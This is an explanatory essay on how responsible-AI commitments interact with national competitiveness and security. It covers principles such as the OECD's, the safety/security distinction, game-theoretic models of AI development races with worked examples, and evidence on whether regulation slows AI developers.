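# Responsible-AI Commitments, National Competitiveness and Security in AI Policy

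## What responsible-AI commitments promise, and what competitiveness and security ask for

Responsible-AI commitments are public promises by companies and governments about how they will build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most name broad aims, such as safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight. The same companies and governments also want to lead in the technology, and many of them treat that lead as a matter of national security. These aims often appear together in a single document without trouble, but they conflict in particular decisions, such as when a company must choose between testing a new model for longer and releasing it before a rival does.

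*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, gives a working definition of responsible development. A system qualifies if most people would find its risks tolerable, given how severe the harms could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. On this account, a responsible developer tests during development and studies social effects before release. It is also willing to delay a release or abandon a project, though competition discourages both.

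### Where the principles came from

Part of the idea is older than the current AI industry. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, worked out a general approach for new technologies, partly through a British research project on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. Their framework has four parts:

- Anticipation: thinking ahead about what a technology might do, including effects nobody intends.
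- Inclusion: bringing the public and affected groups into decisions about it.
- Reflexivity: innovators questioning their own assumptions and purposes.
- Responsiveness: changing course when new knowledge or public concern calls for it.

Around 2014, the British research councils adopted a short version (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), and the European Commission built similar ideas into its research funding.

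AI companies began writing their own principles a few years later, sometimes under pressure from staff. Google had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military's Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. In June Google published seven principles, which included avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. It also said it would not pursue certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google described the principles as "concrete standards", but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that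 Google's chief executive did not specify how anyone would hold the company to them.

Governments followed in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted what it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. All 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD revised the text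 in 2023 and 2024, adding among other things that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Companies have since made more specific voluntary commitments, notably at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

More than 50 experts from different disciplines helped to scope the OECD principles, and their separate contributions are still visible in the text. Computer scientists contributed problems that a developer can study and test for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidents such as harmful side effects, and with the difficulty of supervising systems at scale. Lawyers contributed existing rights (privacy, non-discrimination, labour rights) and the idea of liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. Ethicists raised questions that testing cannot settle,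 such as which differences in treatment are unfair and which systems nobody should build. Social scientists extended concern from a product's users to everyone it affects. They also drew attention to what the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risks, where a technology works as designed but changes incentives for the worse, for instance by making military conflict more likely. Security specialists added the threat of adversaries who study a system in order to break it, steal it or turn it against others.

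Much of this inheritance assumes time and openness. Consulting the public takes months, and outsiders cannot discuss a system that its developer keeps secret. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI model drafted and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University edited, argues that responsible innovation was not built for speed, secrecy or geopolitical rivalry. That seems right about the procedures but less clearly right about the aims, since a developer in a hurry can still decide in advance what would make it stop.

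### What people mean by competitiveness

For a company, competitiveness usually means market share. Being first can bring customers who later find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But Askell and colleagues do not assume that being first is always an advantage. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. How much a safety delay hurts a company's competitiveness depends heavily on which of these effects is stronger in AI.

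For a country, competitiveness can mean productivity, which depends on how widely businesses and public services use AI as well as on who builds the best model. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, leans towards this view in the Council's June 2026 interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He expects questions about liability, customer consent, data centres and electricity to slow adoption even after a very capable model exists. He says others believe that the first developer to build a model able to write its own successor will gain a permanent lead. People who believe this will consider a month's delay much more harmful.

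Competitiveness can also mean setting the standards that others must meet. If a company's safety tests become the international norm, its rivals must adapt to tests it has already passed. The OECD hopes to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, applied the argument to the United States in a Fox News opinion piece, writing that America leads when it sets smart national standards for emerging technologies.

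Whichever meaning a government intends, it has to work largely through private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. The years and categories do not match exactly, but a gap of about thirty to one leaves little doubt that private companies do most of the AI development.

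### What people mean by security, and how it differs from safety

"Security" is just as slippery. It can mean protecting a model from theft. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. It can mean preventing misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack. And it can mean military advantage. The current US National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future of military power", a line that CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes before making its own case for a more restrained American strategy. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank.)

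A policy can help with one of these goals and hurt another. A country could be well ahead of its main rival and still be exposed to threats from others. Mallaby complains that officials in Washington talk about staying ahead of China but not about criminals and terrorists getting hold of dangerous models. He is particularly worried about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety, in this narrow sense, concerns unintended harm from causes such as design flaws, unfamiliar conditions or goals that do not match what people want, while security concerns deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation.

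They illustrate the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to see whether noise has changed anything. This protects against accidents, but an eavesdropper can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. To guard against that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. A safeguard against accidents can therefore fail completely against an opponent, and testing for one does not cover the other. A self-driving car may handle every ordinary road well and still be open to hackers, and a medical system may keep its data secure and still give biased advice.

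Safety and security affect each other. A hacker who takes over a car can make it crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. Sometimes the two goals conflict, as when a developer publishes details that help outside researchers find faults but also help attackers.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) extends safety to cover ethical, fair and transparent behaviour. Companies that promise "safety" often mean to include preventing misuse. It helps to check which sense a promise uses before judging whether anyone kept it.

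### The trilemma

In February 2026 Mallaby and his Council on Foreign Relations colleague Sebastian Elbaum published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs*. They describe a conflict between economic, societal and national security. In Mallaby's later summary, American policymakers are trying to keep innovation alive, calm an anxious public and stay ahead of China at the same time.

Each pair of goals can conflict. Strict rules may reassure the public but slow the companies that drive growth. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival may protect a military lead but cost the chipmakers revenue. A rush to stay ahead may leave too little time to protect the public from a faulty system. Mallaby says only that the goals pull against each other "in certain respects", which is a weaker claim than a strict trilemma, where nobody can have all three.

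Several writers think even this overstates the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* holds that safety, broadly shared benefits and a lead over China are "not inherently in tension". It argues that if the United States keeps its chips, chipmaking tools and models out of Chinese hands, the resulting lead gives it room to regulate at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also believe that the country can regulate at home without stifling competition, but they deny that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, and the Council's argument depends on those controls working. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They want governments to build up regulatory capacity now but avoid heavy rules until the need is clear.

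These arguments give good reason to think that the conflict is smaller than people often assume, and that a government should first look for measures that require little sacrifice. Some of its decisions will still involve the conflict.

### Four more weeks of testing

Suppose a laboratory has finished a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its safety team wants four more weeks of tests, which might reveal that the model behaves badly in unusual situations or that users can talk it into helping with a cyberattack. The sales team points out that a competitor is about to release a similar model.

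Some invented numbers show why the company and the public may disagree. Suppose the delay costs the company $100 million in profit, and the tests cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $5 billion, or $200 million, so waiting is worth it for society even if all of the company's lost profit counts as a loss to society. But if the company would pay for only a quarter of the damage, its own expected saving is $50 million, and waiting leaves it $50 million worse off.

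Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect a gap of this kind. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they may not pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product and may have no way to make the company compensate them. Askell and colleagues treat the profit-seeking company as something like a worst case. They do not think companies care only about profit, and a laboratory's staff might well insist on the tests anyway.

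How much the country loses is harder to estimate. Mallaby put Chinese developers about eight months behind the American frontier in June 2026. A four-week delay is roughly a ninth of that lead, but would be nearly a third of a three-month lead. However, a later release doesn't necessarily slow development. If the laboratory's researchers keep building the next model during testing, the country loses four weeks of use and perhaps no research time. If the tests tie up the same engineers and computers, it also loses some research time. People debating whether safety work shrinks the lead often overlook this distinction.

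### Four replies to the conflict

A policy can rank the aims in advance. Mallaby would put safety first when a model is due for release. He proposes a federal authority, like those that oversee aircraft and medicines, with compulsory tests and the power to block a model that gives advice on building a bioweapon. Under such a rule, the laboratory takes its four weeks even if the sales team objects. A government that scraps testing requirements to protect its lead ranks the aims in the opposite order. In both cases companies know which aim takes priority, but the rule does not bind developers abroad.

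Another reply is to make safety commitments conditional on what rivals do. The laboratory promises to test for four weeks unless a competitor releases a comparable model without doing so. This keeps a careful company from being the only one to bear the burden of testing, which may make the promise easier to give. The drawbacks are that one careless competitor can free all the others from their promises, and that someone has to judge what the competitor actually did.

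A government can also make safety a condition of something the company wants, such as a public contract, faster permission for a data centre or protection from some lawsuits. In the invented example, any benefit worth more than $50 million to the company would persuade it to wait. Liability could persuade it without any reward, if the company had to pay for more than half of the damage. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), favours shaping market incentives over setting rigid rules, which it expects to work badly when technology changes fast. Governments can bargain with each other in the same way, with one offering another access to technology in return for safeguards.

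The remaining reply is to change what rivals do. If every competitor waited the same four weeks, the laboratory would lose far fewer customers and avoid most of the $100 million cost. Companies can make some progress towards this by sharing safety research and opening their work to oversight, as Askell and colleagues suggest. Mallaby doubts that any laboratory can slow the race by holding back alone. He thinks it would take a government, and probably the American and Chinese governments acting together. Governments can also use export controls to slow a rival without its agreement. But a government under export controls may be less willing to sign an agreement, and Mallaby would consider giving up some of the chip restrictions to get one.

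## How a race weakens the incentive for safety: the formal models

A laboratory deciding whether to spend four more weeks on tests has to guess what its competitor will do, and the competitor must guess in return. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Researchers analyze most models of AI races by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own. The models help identify which features make a race dangerous, but their units are invented, so a result such as "a 75% chance of disaster" is not a forecast.

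### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later papers build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then uses its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

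A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ (delta). Suppose the leading team chooses safety s. If the trailing team accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e when the leader's system works and nothing when it fails, which averages s(1 − e). To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − Δ. Its average payoff is then about s − Δ. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

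s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken. Going lower would add risk without helping it win, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.25 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the trailing team could win with safety just under 0.35 and get an expected payoff of the same amount, which is more than the 0.30 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.5, the trailing team can get no more than 0.25 by winning, and it gets 0.25 by losing. If e falls to 0.25, the leader can take complete precautions and still win.

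The trailing team loses in this equilibrium, but the leader takes risks because of it. When e = 0.5, the trailing team keeps its own safety at 0.25, so it would win if the leader became any more careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later derived the same pair of choices as a special case of a broader model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. A high μ means that ability matters a lot and that skimping on precautions gains a team relatively little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

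| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

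Complete ignorance is the safest condition, although people usually hope that openness will calm a race. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as in the last row, but private knowledge tends to be safer when enmity is high. With public knowledge, the danger comes from the two leading teams being close together, while with private knowledge it comes from all the teams being weak, because a weak team assumes that it is probably behind.

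Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Another way to reduce enmity is a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies that idea using the same model. If sharing reduced enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the leader's safety would double.

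### When a promise is enough

Nobody makes promises in Armstrong's model. A simpler model, in which two companies each choose to be careful or to cut corners, can show when a promise could help. In each cell below, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

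The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In either game, both companies would rather get 3 each than 1 each. The games differ only in what a company gets by cutting corners while its rival is careful, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game.

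In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. Even if B promises to be careful and A believes it, A gets 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by being careful. B knows this, and has the same incentive to break its promise.

In the assurance game, A does best to be careful if B is careful too. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p to A on average, and cutting corners is worth 2p + (1 − p). Being careful is therefore better when p is above one half. A believable promise can raise p above one half, and both companies will then want to keep their word. Without such a promise, each may cut corners only because it expects the other to.

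Askell and colleagues list five things that make careful behaviour more likely. In the assurance game above, they work like this:

- High trust: A becomes more confident that B will be careful, so p rises.
- Shared upside: both being careful becomes more valuable, say 4 instead of 3.
- Low exposure: being the only careful company hurts less, say 0.5 instead of 0.
- Low advantage: cutting corners against a careful rival pays less, say 1 instead of 2.
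- Shared downside: both cutting corners becomes worse, say 0.5 instead of 1.

Any one of the last four changes reduces the confidence that A needs from a half to a third.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to fix. More trust doesn't help, and neither does making it slightly worse for both companies to cut corners. Each company has to gain more from mutual care than from taking advantage of a careful rival. Liability could do this. If a company that cut corners expected to pay damages of 2 when its rival had been careful, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2 and the game would become the assurance game. Drug companies also want to be first to market, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they have not raced to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures.

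Repetition can help too. Suppose that after each round the companies might face the same choice again, and that each will cut corners forever once the other has. With the payoffs above, being careful is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round. They also admit that in practice care comes in degrees, and that a company may not be able to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement.

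People who want their country to race often say that a rival is already racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work. As the tables show, the assumption makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country would race whatever its rival did. If the rival's behaviour is the reason for racing, the country is in something closer to an assurance game, and trustworthy evidence that the rival had slowed down should change its mind.

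### Commitments backed by penalties

In evolutionary game theory models, developers copy whichever strategies have been earning more, so they don't need to calculate an equilibrium, and the researcher watches which strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (2019) applies this method to a race that takes a certain number of development steps. Safe developers pay an extra cost at each step and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move faster, but they risk suffering a disaster.

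Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used this approach to compare general rules with voluntary agreements in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They worry that general rules, by punishing all fast development, would lose the benefits that some of it may bring to society when the risk is low. In their alternative, developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and only those who join and then break it face a penalty. They found that this produced socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race that they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty.

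Suppose both companies in the prisoner's dilemma table sign a pledge to be careful, and breaking it lowers a company's payoff by 2. Cutting corners then yields 2 against a careful rival and −1 against one that also cuts corners, while being careful yields 3 and 0. With this penalty, each company does better by keeping the pledge whatever the other does. However, a company that signs alone could end up with 0 while its rival gets 4, so it would want the pledge to bind only once both have signed.

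This result applies to commitments that somebody enforces, and gives little support to promises that a company can break without penalty. Askell and colleagues describe a similar contrast in older industries, where the nuclear power operators' inspection scheme has a better reputation than the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

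### Close rivals and secret capabilities

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. Write k for a state's capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. If state 1 leads by 0.25, it wins about 56% of the time when m = 1 and about 92% of the time when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's model.

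More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from this that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress can increase the danger by making states think that cutting corners will help them win.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In one simulation with high enmity (e = 0.9), public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. This result limits the earlier finding that openness is dangerous, which depended partly on the assumption that the best performer always wins.

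Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The Sputnik satellite launch in 1957, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within months. These examples make the theory easier to understand, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

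Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races by letting states wait and learn how to use a technology more safely. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a highly hostile state that is behind and still has a real chance of winning may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up reduces its need to gamble, which lowers the shared risk.

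They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. Suppose a weapon has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so nobody uses it. Research then cuts that chance to 20%, and a state decides the weapon is worth using, which raises the risk from that weapon from zero to 20%. This is most likely when rivals have been avoiding the riskiest technology, because if they already use it, safety research can't prompt them to start.

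There is a little experimental evidence about falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and the first round all influenced how safely they played. This fits the idea of a desperate laggard. However, the race was short, unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and the main findings came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a preplanned test to produce chance findings.

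If a capable laggard is dangerous, the leader may have a reason to help it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it does depends on the size of the gap. So neither a larger nor a smaller lead is always safer.

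### Races in which companies can stop or slow down

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model when companies would restrain themselves over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. In one version, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (beta). The rate of disaster is λ (lambda) while the more advanced company keeps going, and a disaster ends both companies' profits.

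Let α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If λ is below 0.25, both companies expect to gain from racing even after allowing for the risk. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both would be better off if they both stopped, but each prefers to continue regardless of what the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.5, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival does, as in an assurance game. Companies can therefore find it easier to agree to stop when the technology is more dangerous, provided they recognise the danger and suffer from it themselves.

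Each company still needs to know whether the other has stopped. If this news travels too slowly, both may race forever. Faster news usually helps, but it also tempts each company to wait until it has seen the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ = 1 in which each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If news takes 3 units of time on average, they can agree to stop together. If it takes 1 unit, waiting for proof becomes too tempting and they race to disaster. If it takes half a unit, a company is willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

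In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle, but the danger may grow as AI gets further ahead. A company can race at full speed or slow to g.

The effective hazard summarises the danger of racing in one number. It is the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the changing risk makes it. Only racing can last when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing can last when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these two values, either can last.

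With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is 0.9 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3, two level companies each expect 0.40 per unit of current profit when both pace themselves and about 0.345 when both race, so both prefer pacing. But a company with a small lead that slows down alone, lets a determined racer catch up and then starts racing again gets only 0.340. The loss from slowing down alone, though small, is enough to keep a profit-seeking company racing if it is sure that its rival will never slow down.

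Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less speed by staying safe. With g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the danger rises steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research, both companies still race under some conditions, however close g comes to 1.

Secret models make pacing harder in the middle range of danger. A company can race internally for months before its rival sees the result, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead it can build. Pacing can survive any delay only when the danger is high enough. Companies here use information about each other to check whether a rival is still holding back and to respond if it isn't. Armstrong warns that information can make a race more dangerous, but in that model teams use it once, to decide how little safety they can get away with.

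Researchers disagree about whether greater danger leads to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the first to deploy gains a large advantage, players may rush however large the shared catastrophe would be. For example, if a company expects its rival to deploy a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe anyway, and its own system has the same 10% chance, holding back does not reduce the risk. Its decision then depends only on the advantage of deploying first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The disagreement is partly about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

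*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) breaks the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the reward for beating competitors. This helps in choosing a policy, since liability would mainly affect the harm to others, while sharing profits would reduce the reward for winning. The paper also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This finding agrees with the older result that more teams usually mean more danger.

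### What happens when the assumptions change

The answer in the two-team example depends on three assumptions: there is one winner, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and precautions always slow a team down.

If several companies can succeed, coming second is less bad, so enmity (e) is low. With a gap of 0.25, the leader can be completely safe once e is 0.25 or less. Askell and colleagues also point out that the race may have no finish line, so that companies must keep working to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially when they are close together, but they would also have more chances to reward or punish each other's behaviour. If a losing developer can also cause a disaster, having only one winner no longer limits the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then invest less in safety, because each state's own precautions do less to protect it.

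Changing who suffers from a disaster can raise or lower the leader's safety. If only the winner suffers, the loser still gets 1 − e. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.25, the trailing team can then count on 0.5 if it loses, so it is less willing to gamble, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. If instead much of the harm falls on the public, so that a disaster leaves both teams with 0.5 rather than 0, each team has less to fear and the leader's safety falls to 0.25. This second case is closer to the usual worry about AI companies, which might pay for only part of the damage they cause.

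Finally, precautions may slow teams down less than the model assumes. If each unit of safety reduces a team's score by h instead of 1, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(h·e), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.25 and e = 1, halving h from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as halving enmity would. If precautions don't slow teams down, the trailing team cannot catch up by skimping on them, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's safety therefore depends heavily on how much real safety measures slow developers down, which cannot be determined from these models.

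## Do safety rules cost a country its lead? The evidence

Politicians and companies that oppose new AI rules often say the rules would hand the lead to China. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This argument holds only if rules slow developers noticeably, slower developers lose the national lead, and losing the lead makes the country less secure. If rules barely slow developers, for example, scrapping them gives up protection for almost no gain in speed.

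Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines similar claims in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and rejects all of them. He criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that every month gained by moving faster improves national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight. Few people state the belief that strongly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Someone with that milder view could accept much of Abiri's evidence and still oppose a particular rule.

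### How much rules slow developers

Most of the available measurements come from other industries. These are some of the cases that Abiri cites:

| Case | Effect | Relevance to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE Bot, China, 2023 | A compulsory security assessment delayed release by about six months | Direct, but only one product under brand-new rules |
| US drug approval | Median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in 2012–2022 | A regulator with money and deadlines can work much faster |
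| UK "sandbox", where financial firms test products under supervision | Approval took 40% less time than the regulator's usual process | Some ways of regulating are faster than others |
| The Dodd-Frank Act, US banking | Costs rose by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs | Badly designed rules can be expensive |
| Data standards at IBM | Checking third-party data took 58% less time | A company's own report about standards, not about a law |

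Abiri cites ERNIE Bot to show that China is not the "wild west" that American companies describe. He is right, and analysts inside China have warned that its rules may slow Chinese developers more than Western ones. But the same case shows that a safety assessment can delay a developer by half a year, a long time given that Sebastian Mallaby put the whole American lead at about eight months.

Abiri replies that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect in August 2023. However, those three weeks are counted from the day the rules took effect, not from when each company had a model ready, so they don't measure how long the companies waited.

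Drug reviews became much faster after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees to fund the work properly, but 9.9 months is still longer than Mallaby's estimate of the lead. An AI regulator that copied the improved system would therefore be too slow for anyone who thinks the lead is vital, unless developers could keep working on their next model during the review.

The sandbox's 40% time saving is relative to the regulator's normal process, so it doesn't show that firms moved faster than they would have with no approval process. Abiri also reports that firms completing the programme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but some of them may have been better firms to begin with. An academic study of the same programme found a much smaller effect, a 15% rise in funding.

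Abiri's most ambitious evidence comes from environmental law. The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental standards prompt enough innovation to more than repay the cost of compliance. Abiri says a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that such rules consistently encourage innovation, and he credits California's zero-emission mandate with helping to create Tesla. But a literature review he also cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, concludes more modestly that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technology.

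Small effects are a good reason to doubt that rules cripple an industry, but they don't show that rules speed it up. California also got the kind of innovation it asked for, which was cleaner cars. Similarly, a law that requires AI testing might produce better tests and safeguards, but there is no obvious reason it would produce more capable models sooner.

At least one figure that Abiri presents as early evidence from AI regulation is about digital assets, not AI. It comes from a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth.

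Safety rules can add both expense and delay. A rule that adds $10 million in paperwork and tests to every new model would take 1% of the budget for a $1 billion model and half the budget for a $20 million one. Costs like this fall mainly on small challengers, as Dodd-Frank's did on small banks, and frontier companies can easily afford them. Delay could threaten a national lead, however, and the evidence on its length ranges from a few weeks to more than half a year. Most of that variation seems to depend on how well the government runs the process.

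### Europe as a test case

Europe is the usual example of what regulation does to a technology industry. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the European Union that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its far-reaching digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes this explanation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that American companies rose because of features of the American system that Europe hasn't managed to copy. Abiri lists the European weaknesses she identifies:

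- Capital markets are shallow and split along national lines, so a growing company has trouble raising large sums.
- Bankruptcy law is harsh, which makes founders and lenders more cautious.
- Immigration policy is restrictive and keeps out skilled workers.
- Labour markets are inflexible, so it is costly to change direction when a project fails.

Some British evidence fits her account. In a survey by Tech Nation, a group that supports start-ups, 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. When Tech Nation reported this to Parliament, the specific problems it mentioned were shortages of specialised talent and of capital for growing companies.

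Bradford also thinks some regulation helps newcomers. The EU's Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms so that smaller firms can compete with them, which may lead to more varied innovation.

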